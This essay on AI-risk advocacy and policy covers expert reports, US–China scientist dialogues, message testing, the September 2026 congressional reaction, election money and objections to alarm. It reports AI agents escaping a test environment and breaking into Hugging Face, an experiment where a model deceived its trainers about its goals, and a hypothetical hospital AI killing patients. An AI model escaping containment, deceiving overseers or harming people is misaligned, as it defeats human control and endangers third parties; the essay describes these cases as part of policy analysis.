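The International AI Safety Report is meant to give every government the same account of the evidence. Governments asked for it at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, chairs it. The report summarises what scientists know about AI systems' abilities and risks, and the possible safeguards, but it doesn't recommend policies. A government that opposes regulation can therefore accept the summary, and an official who wants to act can cite a document her own country helped produce.

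China Daily's coverage suggests how this works outside the West. The newspaper told readers that the 2026 edition highlighted China's own AI safety framework and the voluntary commitments of 17 Chinese companies. It also picked out China's 24.2 per cent share of notable models in 2024. A Chinese official who read this could see AI safety as something her country already does, which is a better start than seeing it as a foreign demand. But a report that everyone can accept also lets readers choose what to notice, so the same official could come away with nothing except national pride.

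### Unofficial talks between Chinese and Western scientists

Diplomats use the term "Track II" for talks between people who don't officially represent their governments. Participants can explore ideas that officials can't yet endorse, then report back to them. The best-known series on AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Bengio began it in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and two scientists from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares the 2024 meeting in Venice with the Russell–Einstein manifesto and the scientists' conferences that followed it.

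The participants have signed a statement at each of their five meetings. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists the early ones: a general call for global action in Oxford, red lines for AI development in Beijing, and a claim in Venice that AI safety is a "global public good". The Shanghai statement of July 2025 was about misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

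In London in 2026, the signatories put other dangers ahead of loss of control. They warned that within a year people with minimal technical skill would gain some of the hacking abilities that only states now have, and that biological misuse would follow soon after. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), they said the cyber threat should serve as a warning of broader challenges, including loss of control. This order may simply reflect how fast AI had improved at hacking, but we would also expect it from scientists who wanted to start with a danger that governments already recognise.

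The meetings can influence policy only if the participants are listened to at home, and some are. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes that Yao is among the leaders of the AI safety institute that China founded in June 2025. Soon afterwards he warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", and called for attention to existential risks. His position resembles Wiesner's in 1961, but Wiesner worked directly with the president as his science adviser, while the Chinese institute's influence on the leadership is hard to judge from outside. Yao was also one of China's most eminent computer scientists long before the dialogues, so he might have had the same post and opinions without them.

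Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue held four similar meetings of Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025, summarised in CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Tsinghua also describes a meeting between Chinese and American scholars at which Senator Bernie Sanders called for governments to work together on potentially catastrophic risks. Sanders was already one of the most outspoken people in Congress on the subject, so his presence is little evidence of whether such meetings convince anyone new.

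### Side events at summits

The official AI summits bring hundreds of officials to one city for a few days, and advocates hold their own events nearby. Segerie praises AI Safety Connect, which has organised large gatherings around the summits and invited people from outside the field. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of doom at 99.999 per cent, spoke at one of them, and Segerie says that some policymakers left shaken. Inviting such a speaker lets a group with a reputation for moderation present the worst case to officials. Segerie recommends this to organisations that believe in the danger but won't name it themselves.

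Hosts can make this difficult. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports criticism that the New Delhi summit of February 2026 physically excluded civil society, despite a recorded 600,000 participants. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes a shift in the agenda from "AI safety" towards adopting AI and using it for development. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* finds that the official programme continued to move away from the most advanced systems, even as company executives spoke of reaching AGI soon.

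### The dispute over candour

Critics see this tact as self-censorship. When Bengio announced an update to the International AI Safety Report in October 2025, Connor Leahy of ControlAI replied that he respected the effort but found it "disheartening" that the update left out superintelligence, existential risk and loss of control, or even played them down. He and others reason that officials will conclude the problem isn't serious if the scientists closest to it won't name it. In the report's defence, the October document was a short update on recent developments, and the full edition of January 2025 has a section on loss of control. Its writers also have to represent experts who disagree with Leahy. But an official with little time is more likely to read the short update than the full report.

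The civil-society submission that named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, is harder to defend, because most of the groups behind it had already signed the appeal for red lines. They meant the submission to gain them access that mentioning a disputed risk might have prevented. Segerie's organisation hesitated for two weeks and pushed to include the risks, then declined to sign and sent its own text. Segerie still calls the other groups' choice a defensible bet about a specific audience.

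Whether building trust first works better than a blunt warning depends on whether advisers go on to raise the danger. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a blunt warning convinces an official 20 per cent of the time and otherwise ends the relationship. A patient adviser keeps her trust 80 per cent of the time, and convinces her half the time when he then raises the danger. The patient approach succeeds 40 per cent of the time, twice as often as the blunt one, if the adviser always raises the danger. If fewer than half of patient advisers do so, because the moment never seems right or the official changes jobs, the blunt approach works better.

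Bluntness may also do less harm than the insiders fear. About a third of the parliamentarians whom García Martínez briefed agreed to support ControlAI's campaign, though they were probably a receptive group. Segerie thinks that public warnings by scientists and company heads have made it much less risky to speak frankly. But he accepts that international institutions limit how far a pure advocacy group can go, and that his own group gets into some rooms because officials see it as a serious technical organisation. He proposes a division of labour in which some groups advise from inside and others, such as ControlAI with its Direct Institutional Plan, press from outside.

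Dean Ball's report from New Delhi complicates both positions. In *The Moving and the Still*, an essay for his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he writes that officials and experts from most countries know that some Americans expect superintelligence soon, but choose to deny that it matters. People at the summit assumed that frontier progress was levelling off and that countries would win by spreading small, cheap models. Segerie blames inaction mainly on the lack of a serious conversation, but if Ball is right, many elites have heard enough to know what they are rejecting.

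Ball gives two reasons for the denial. The first is that if superintelligence is coming, these countries' plans may be worthless, and they would rather talk about areas where they feel capable than about American chips and data centres. The second is that they hear "AGI" as the language of a would-be colonial power. The accounts by Brookings and IAPS support his observation that the official agenda had moved elsewhere, but his explanation for the shift is one visitor's interpretation of conversations he witnessed.

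Ball had gone to Delhi to talk openly about superintelligence, though an insider could take this episode as proof that using the wrong vocabulary loses people access to decision-makers. In a report they brought, he and Anton Leicht told other countries that the United States was spending about a trillion dollars that year to build superintelligence, and that those countries probably had no strategy for the consequences. They asked only for plans that would still work if the American technologists were right, not for agreement that they were. Ball is optimistic that they changed at least some minds, though he thinks the gains were small.

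## The case that events and voters move politicians more than briefings do

If Ball is right that many officials have heard about superintelligence and would rather not think about it, explaining it to them again may not help. Some people who worry about AI conclude that politicians change course when an event frightens them, when they expect to lose votes, or when someone spends heavily for or against them. On this view a private briefing adds little, because a politician who leaves the meeting convinced still has the same voters and donors.

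Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, behaved much as this view predicts. In 2025 he said Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, as voters turned against the data centres that AI companies need, he said the state would stop issuing permits for them. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, counts him among a growing number of Republicans who switched abruptly as the backlash grew. He could change his position on data centres without having any opinion on whether AI might escape human control.

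Political interest can also fall while the technology advances. Whittlestone, who advises a British think tank on extreme risks, points out in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that the "AI Safety Summit" of November 2023 had become an "AI Action Summit" by early 2025, when the US vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience he wasn't there to talk about AI safety. AI systems had become more capable between the two summits, so evidence about the technology can hardly explain the change. Whittlestone suggests it came from new governments, competing priorities and a stronger sense of rivalry over AI.

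### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of how such shifts turn into policy in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three streams that mostly flow separately. In the problem stream, people argue over which conditions deserve the government's attention. In the policy stream, officials, analysts and academics work out proposals and check whether they are feasible and affordable. The politics stream contains elections, the public mood and the strength of organised interests. A policy window opens when the streams meet, so that politicians recognise a problem, have a proposal available and see an advantage in acting, and it usually closes soon afterwards.

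On this view, briefings can achieve less than the previous two groups of advocates hope. A campaigner can't create a policy window by talking to officials one at a time, but she can have a decent bill ready when one opens. Whittlestone recommends drafting blueprints now for regulation that has no chance of passing today. Until interest rises, she would also promote measures that governments have other good reasons to want, such as preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

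Companies can also use a policy window. In September 2026, as alarm spread in Congress, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote: "The AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it." According to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, OpenAI and other companies say publicly that they welcome sensible rules but have at times warned privately against steps they consider too burdensome.

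Kingdon's theory is easier to apply to the past than to the future, because once the outcome is known, an analyst can always say that a window was open or that a stream was missing. Campaigners can still use the theory to decide what to check before they put all their effort into one stream.

### Getting the public to care

When few voters care about an issue, a senator can please the companies that lobby her without losing her seat. For this reason, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, argues for mobilising the public. They point to the cryptocurrency industry, whose political success AI investors are now trying to copy. They also cite research that credits nearly 300 American interest groups with a measurable effect on policy since 1945. Pressure from voters can move a senator even if she has no beliefs about superintelligence. Segerie also treats public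 pressure as a separate route to action, one that works by making inaction politically risky.

Getting people to care is difficult. Trippenbach and colleagues think warnings of extinction work badly on the general public because people defend themselves against reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage little with dangers unconnected to their own experience. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letters and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot.

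Two of these researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that uses media campaigns to raise concern about AI. In June 2025 Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. But when Seismic asked how AI might affect things they already cared about, 60 per cent worried that it would replace human relationships and 57 per cent that it would cause mass unemployment. People who wanted more regulation outnumbered those satisfied with current rules by three to one. Seismic's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) identifies five groups of people who have such worries and are regularly active in politics, and predicts that a single scandal could prompt them to act.

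Trippenbach and colleagues then wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages at random and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Respondents therefore saw each message about three times and had to choose between messages instead of calling them all important.

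Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Inequality and mental health scored lower, though one badly received message about an AI therapist accounts for much of the mental-health result. Existential risk ranked last overall and was worst or second worst in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

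This method shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any message would get them to write to their representative. Even the weakest message might strongly affect a few people. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely saw this as a political issue and thought it was up to them to retrain. Voters who mobilise over children and jobs may also get laws about those issues rather than loss of control. Segerie reports that the G7, the group of large rich democracies, recently made child safety its main AI concern, while its ministers left loss of control out of their declaration.

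### September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August technical report. Anthropic reported a similar scare.

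On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, giving up his shares to speak publicly. He had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic for about three years, the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people who build AI sincerely think it could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that two researchers still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, supported him. Marks wrote that extinction could come in the next few years. Hubinger put its probability at more than 10 per cent, an estimate that Hindustan Times attributed to a top scientist at the firm without naming him.

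Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Republicans joined them, and their proposals differed widely:

| Who | Response |
|---|---|
| Anna Paulina Luna (Republican, House) | A special session of Congress on AI |
| Ro Khanna (Democrat, House) | A federal agency like those for nuclear energy and aviation, and "kill switches" for dangerous systems |
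| Ted Lieu (Democrat, House) | His existing bipartisan bill to require a kill switch that a human can activate |
| Ruben Gallego (Democrat, Senate) | A bipartisan select committee on AI |
| Chris Van Hollen (Democrat, Senate) | Urgent talks with China on safeguards and testing |
| Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) and Ted Cruz (Republican), Senate | A bill to make developers test models with government experts, aimed at nuclear and biological threats |
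| Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat), Senate | Letters to Sam Altman about the break-in, and an investigation by Hawley's subcommittee |
| Bernie Sanders (independent, Senate) and Greg Casar (Democrat, House) | A pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence |

Lieu and another House Democrat, Bill Foster, had also suggested a select committee to their party's leader, Hakeem Jeffries, the week before. Some of the other ideas were not new either. Hawley and Blumenthal already had a bill to require testing, and in June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would make developers report incidents and submit to audits. This fits Kingdon's account, in which politicians who suddenly want to act use whatever proposals are already available. But Klobuchar's bill had no published text, and the House had only four working days left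 before the election.

Some politicians resisted. Cruz called the danger "scary stuff" on television, yet he and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts asking whether Coxon was working with nonprofits that fund liberal causes. Coxon said the decision was his own. A senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The Democrat still favoured a select committee, because it would save their own staff from having to learn about AI. The Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, warned that emergency legislation would make the US lose the race with China, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

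On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow down. Three days later Sanders appeared with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, at a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington organised by the Future of Life Institute. Both attacked technology "oligarchs" and demanded laws to slow AI. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) describes a programme that combined Coxon's warning with more immediate concerns. The speakers included a teachers' union president, Catholic and evangelical leaders, and Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot. Some speakers hoped to make AI an issue in the midterms.

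Trump was not persuaded. He called AI's supposed risks to humanity a "hoax" and people who wanted to slow down "treasonists", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. But Vice-President Vance, who had dismissed AI safety in Paris, said on the day of the assembly that firms "building Frankenstein" should stop voluntarily.

These two weeks are the best recent evidence that events move politicians faster than briefings do. By July, after more than three years, Segerie had counted 40 members of Congress who had ever discussed loss of control or human-level AI in public. In September, dozens called for action within days, though some must have been among those 40. The cause of the shift is hard to establish because the break-in, the resignation and an approaching election came close together.

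But Congress reacted to an expert telling people plainly that AI might kill them, not to a disaster, and ControlAI gives the same warning in its briefings. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, said most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. Extinction did worst of the themes in the message test, but that doesn't contradict Congress's reaction. The test's respondents were ordinary Americans, and the first people to react in September were legislators, who may respond to a warning that doesn't move most of their voters.

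### What the voters said in November

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and took six governorships from the Republicans. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial" (23 per cent) or "major" (33 per cent) factor in their vote for Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) concludes that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to deal with AI.

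The question combines AI and data centres, which people can feel very differently about. Someone who fears a higher electricity bill from a nearby data centre would give the same answer as someone who fears extinction. Published accounts also differ on what the question covered. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes it as being about "AI and data centers", while Nazzaro and Frazin report the same 23 and 33 per cent as answers about data centres alone. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) refers to "AI data centers".

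Voters' views on data centres are related to their views on AI. CBS News found that people who think AI does more harm than good, a group that includes most voters, oppose having a data centre in their community, while those who expect AI to help society are more open to one. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, says data centres represent people's fear of losing their jobs to AI as well as their concern about energy prices. He has an interest in reading the result that way, but it is plausible, since a data centre is one of the few parts of AI that people can see.

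A voter can also call several things a major factor, and the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked higher. Most Republicans told CBS News they opposed a data centre in their area, yet they mostly voted Republican. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms anyway, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes. So the 56 per cent doesn't measure how many votes the issue changed.

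Local ballot measures are clearer evidence, but on a narrower question. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports 41 measures on restricting data centres in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. Voters sided against the industry on every measure except one in Harwood, North Dakota. Towns that hold such a vote probably have unusually strong opposition, but politicians elsewhere could still see that the industry was losing these votes. In Texas, Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who said his halt to permits was a halt "in name only".

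Some winners linked local complaints about data centres to the wider danger of AI. William Lawrence, a Democrat from Michigan, built his House campaign on opposition to data centres and also called for a pause in AI development. His campaign suggests how public anger over electricity could help elect members of Congress willing to restrict advanced AI. But a member who won only on electricity bills could satisfy voters by making data centres pay for their own power, without restricting AI.

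Politicians also kept guarding their own influence after the election. In November some incoming Democratic committee leaders lobbied against a select committee on AI because it would take subjects away from their committees. But more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which will help write bills and advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions.

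### The money on each side

Both sides of the regulation debate tried to influence who would sit in that Congress. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), had $125 million from donors including OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It wants one national set of AI rules instead of separate state laws. Public First Action, which supports more government oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

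Leading the Future put $27.38 million into primaries because it thought money did more there to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI. By April it was claiming wins in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Its Democratic arm spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had backed AI regulation, and he lost his primary in June.

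Leading the Future did worse in November. Laurie Buckhout, whom it had helped win a Republican primary in North Carolina, lost to a Democrat. So did Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, after two committees, one of them an arm of Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million on her. Advocates of regulation also had mixed results. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that several Republicans supported by Public First were defeated, while the group did better with Democrats. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote several California AI laws and won a House seat.

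Counting winners is a poor way to judge this spending. Leading the Future saved most of its money for candidates who were already likely to win, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, so its many victories prove little. Neither do its few defeats in close races, since Republicans lost almost all of those that year. The money may mainly affect politicians who are never targeted. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, says the aim was to intimidate lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out". A legislator who watched $8 million go into defeating Bores might well leave AI to someone else, even after a good briefing.

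There is some evidence of influence on legislation too. Hindustan Times reports that California and New York would have passed laws with higher penalties and more liability for companies without opposition from groups such as Leading the Future.

### Who recognises a warning

Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, argues that waiting for a shock to move politicians would fail even if the shock came. Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development. She says an event works as a warning only if people already believe that such an event would show that AI is dangerous and requires urgent action, they can recognise the event quickly, and it points to an appropriate next step.

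She imagines an AI system that runs intensive-care machines and decides that several thousand patients would be better off dead. One hospital blames a power cut and another blames a faulty software update. Relatives suspect murder. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have lost interest, and some start a debate about end-of-life care. The next similar event worries everyone less because they have heard the story before.

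Her own conversion happened in the opposite way. She knew enough about linguistics and computing to have a firm view of what it would mean if a machine could hold a conversation. When ChatGPT did so, she left her job in another field and started PauseAI US within months. She says she had done most of the thinking beforehand.

Experts can miss a warning too. Elmore says people in AI safety used to agree that they would want to shut everything down if they saw an AI system deceive its trainers about its goals. When researchers at Anthropic published an experiment in which a model did something like this, specialists argued about whether it was what they had feared, and the chance to act on it passed.

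In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie uses her conditions to explain why Anthropic's Mythos model didn't alarm most policymakers about AI in general. He concedes that Mythos, and the meeting between Anthropic and the White House that followed, may have raised political awareness of cyber risk more than all civil-society groups combined. But the ministers' advisers he met still suspected hype and were concerned only about cyberattacks. The American executive order that followed almost failed, and it doesn't cover biological weapons or loss of control. Officials already had a category for hacking, so they could use that part of the news.

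The Hugging Face break-in fits the same account fairly well. In July, politicians would have found it alarming only if they understood why it matters that agents leave a test environment. Coxon's post needed no such background, but it did not meet Elmore's third condition well, as the range of proposals in Congress shows. Congress was in recess for part of the interval, which is another possible explanation for the timing.

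*Warning shots for AI existential risk* adds further conditions that preparation can't always meet. People must blame AI for the event, and the event must make them want to restrain AI development. A large cyberattack could easily have the opposite effect, because governments might buy more AI to defend themselves. The essay also cites COVID-19, which killed at least 15 million people and still led to surprisingly little preparation for the next pandemic. It concludes that there may never be an event that produces an adequate response. The people who wrote it already want an immediate halt to advanced AI, but the pandemic example doesn't depend on their views about AI.

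One reader of Elmore's essay agreed that persuasion has to come first, but thought that if opportunities arrive in bursts, campaigners should keep proposals in reserve, build relationships before they need them, and avoid damaging their credibility with claims that will sound reasonable only after something has happened. Elmore accepted all of this, but added that someone still has to do the slow work of convincing people beforehand, or nobody will connect the event with the warning.

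## The case against trying to shape elite opinion on AI risk

Elmore and the reader who questioned her disagree about how to prepare for a shock, but both assume that more officials should fear advanced AI. Many people reject that assumption, including some who believe AI could be extremely dangerous but expect a campaign to alarm officials to do more harm than good.

### Extinction and present harms

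A minister can work seriously on only a few issues at a time. Spending time on superintelligence leaves her less for problems that are already hurting people, such as deepfake pornography and software that wrongly denies people a benefit. In a 2023 editorial, the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a passage in which the journal called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive.

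Money is also at stake. *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in Science the same year, noted that large AI companies were apparently investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that deal with harm from their current systems. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. A company can look responsible by talking about a danger ten years away, without fixing its current products.

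Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about either AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate problems, or its benefits, while a control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone. Depending on the study, participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

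The headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in February, and again in June. They didn't reliably reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants considered more likely than catastrophe.

One exception came in May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi were testing dozens of hypotheses, so they adjusted for the chance that some would look significant by luck. After the adjustment, the result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.051). In June, with a larger sample, people who had read about extinction rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Reading about extinction therefore probably distracts ordinary readers from immediate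 harms only slightly or not at all.

A survey respondent can give high ratings to both extinction and bias, but a committee with four hearing days left has to choose between them. The participants also read a few headlines once and answered straight away, while an official may hear about extinction from the same advisers for years. Testing the objection on officials would require comparing how committees, regulators and research funders spent their time and money before and after they took up extinction risk, ideally alongside similar bodies that never did.

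The best reply is that worries about AI usually reinforce each other, as *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues. A legislator who starts to worry about extinction may vote for independent testing or incident reports, which can also help people harmed by a biased system. Events in 2026 give this some support. The G7 put child safety first on its agenda, and the Pro-Human Assembly in September combined Coxon's warning about extinction with present harms. The objection may fit Britain in 2023 better, since the government focused its money and its summit on the most advanced models. But we don't know whether the £100 million would otherwise have gone to work on bias.

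### A small network with a lot of money

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members now prioritize preventing an AI catastrophe. Its largest funder in this area is Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that by October 2023 Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models. It also reports that several AI think tanks had appeared in Washington within months, most of them linked to effective altruism. One, launched in August, had already met two dozen lawmakers. Matsakis thought the groups shared an ideology, despite disagreeing about some specifics, and that lawmakers would need to hear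 from people outside it.

That month, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarises the findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to help him write AI legislation, and each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries, but many of Politico's sources called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Critics also feared that a focus on long-term risk would divert Congress from rules that would restrict technology companies sooner.

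Funding is only part of this objection. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety community recruits people and decides what to believe, looking at its online forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. They say these activities reinforce one another. In the typical path they describe, a student joins a university group, reads its books and forums, takes a job at a technology company because of what she read, and later notices that the same community is shaping what policymakers think. They call this community an epistemic community, Haas's term for a network of experts who advise governments. Haas was interested in what such networks can achieve, but Ahmed and colleagues argue that this one mixes its moral convictions with its claims to knowledge, so outsiders need to understand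 its culture before they can judge what it says.

A minister who hears the same warning from a think tank, a fellow in her office and a visiting scientist may think that three independent sources agree, even if all three learned the argument in the same place and depend on grants from the same foundation. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that by building their own intellectual ecosystem, AI safety researchers escaped some of academia's baggage but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. Segerie advises that officials should hear the message from several unconnected people, but this depends on finding people who really are unconnected.

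Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the US military, put the objection harshly in September 2026. ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) reports that he compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. He wrote that the old vanguard and the new one both claim special knowledge, whether of where history is going or of the probabilities, and both conclude that a few enlightened people must restrict everyone else for their own good.

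AI safety advocates reply that the industry has far more access to officials than they do. In Britain, lgonza counts at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025. The technology department held 314 of them, about five a week. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while everyone from outside industry had 28 combined. ControlAI had roughly one meeting with ministers across all departments, partly because it concentrates on ordinary parliamentarians. The essay, whose writers have ties to ControlAI, concedes that meeting companies is part of a minister's job.

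Lobbying of the European Commission is similarly unbalanced. Corporate Europe Observatory counted ten meetings on AI between Google and senior Commission officials in 2023, nearly as many as all of civil society had. By 2025, the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists were working on the EU's digital laws, more than the 720 members of the European Parliament.

Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on US federal lobbying in 2022, Lazzaro notes, though that total covers all the issues they lobby on, not just AI. AI companies have since become large lobbyists too. OpenAI spent a record $2.22 million in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams by campaigners for regulation.

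Anthropic's presence on that list complicates the comparison, because its meetings with ministers count as industry access even though the company has many ties to effective altruism and paid for half of Public First Action, which supports more regulation. Even so, the figures make it hard to believe that the safety network dominates what officials hear. The complaint about a mandate remains, because officials know whom a Google lobbyist works for but may not know who pays an adviser in their own office.

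The case for disclosure is therefore stronger than the case for silence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code that would require researchers to document their work openly and disclose the results of attempts to break it, so that outsiders can challenge a claim without having to trust the community behind it. Congressional offices could also publish who pays each fellow.

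It is unclear how much the fellows influenced the senators. Of the four, Segerie lists only Blumenthal among those who push for safety even when it hurts them. If paying an adviser's salary were enough to win over a senator, we would expect the other three to push harder. Blumenthal's fellow may have persuaded him, or he may have wanted a fellow because he was already worried.

### Warnings that suit the companies giving them

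A warning that a new model is too dangerous to release also suggests to officials that the company has built something remarkable. García Martínez met parliamentarians who suspected that such warnings promote the company, and so did Segerie after Anthropic announced Mythos. Warnings can also lead to rules that protect the leading companies. A licence that costs ten million dollars would be a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but might put a start-up out of business.

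Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, applied this suspicion to the alarm of September 2026. Writing in The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine, they said Coxon's statement had produced mass panic, the worst possible conditions for making policy. They pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were spending their investors' money quickly, and suggested that this could be the real reason the companies wanted a slowdown. Sam Altman had just said that OpenAI would not go public that year because of "everything happening with safety". Dario Amodei had suggested that the biggest companies should be allowed to coordinate on how fast they develop AI, and there were signs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already setting up a body to regulate themselves. Wimbish and Dayen called this "cartelization". They interpreted Amodei's statement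 that the government and the public needed a stake in AI as a request for taxpayers' money.

If AI companies all slowed down together, each would keep its place and save some of the enormous sums it spends to avoid falling behind. Companies like to agree on prices for the same reason. A cartel agreement could be worded the same way as a sincere agreement on safety. An official could try to tell them apart by asking whether outsiders can check compliance and whether the rules restrict the leaders at least as much as newcomers.

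But commercial interest doesn't reliably produce warnings. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have as much at stake as anyone, and ABC Color reports that they are trying to win over the public with a more positive message. OpenAI's president helped fund Leading the Future, which opposes state AI laws and the candidates who support them. That spending would make little sense if the company's warnings were a plan to get itself regulated. The suspicion fits Anthropic better, since the company both warns of danger and pays for campaigns in favour of rules.

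Some people have also lost a great deal by giving warnings. Coxon gave up his shares to speak, and many of the scientists who signed the 2023 statement had no shares to protect. In late September, OpenAI scrapped the release of its newest model because it seemed too dangerous in testing. That was an expensive decision, which suggests it was not made for publicity.

A self-serving warning can still be true, as it would be if a tobacco company warned that a rival's cigarettes were lethal. The motive matters more when the company asks for something. An official can accept Amodei's account of the danger and still refuse to relax competition law. Wimbish and Dayen want her to use existing laws, which may be enough for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. But much of that law punishes harm after it happens, which would be no help if the harm were extinction.

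### Warnings that start races

Someone who learns that a technology could overpower humanity may decide that nobody should build it, or that they should build it before someone worse does. Leaders with rivals are especially likely to decide to build it first.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, calls it pessimization when an effort brings about the outcome it was meant to prevent. He thinks this can happen when advocates raise the alarm without concrete proposals. Frightened people want to act, and without a better option they may join the race to build AI or found new laboratories.

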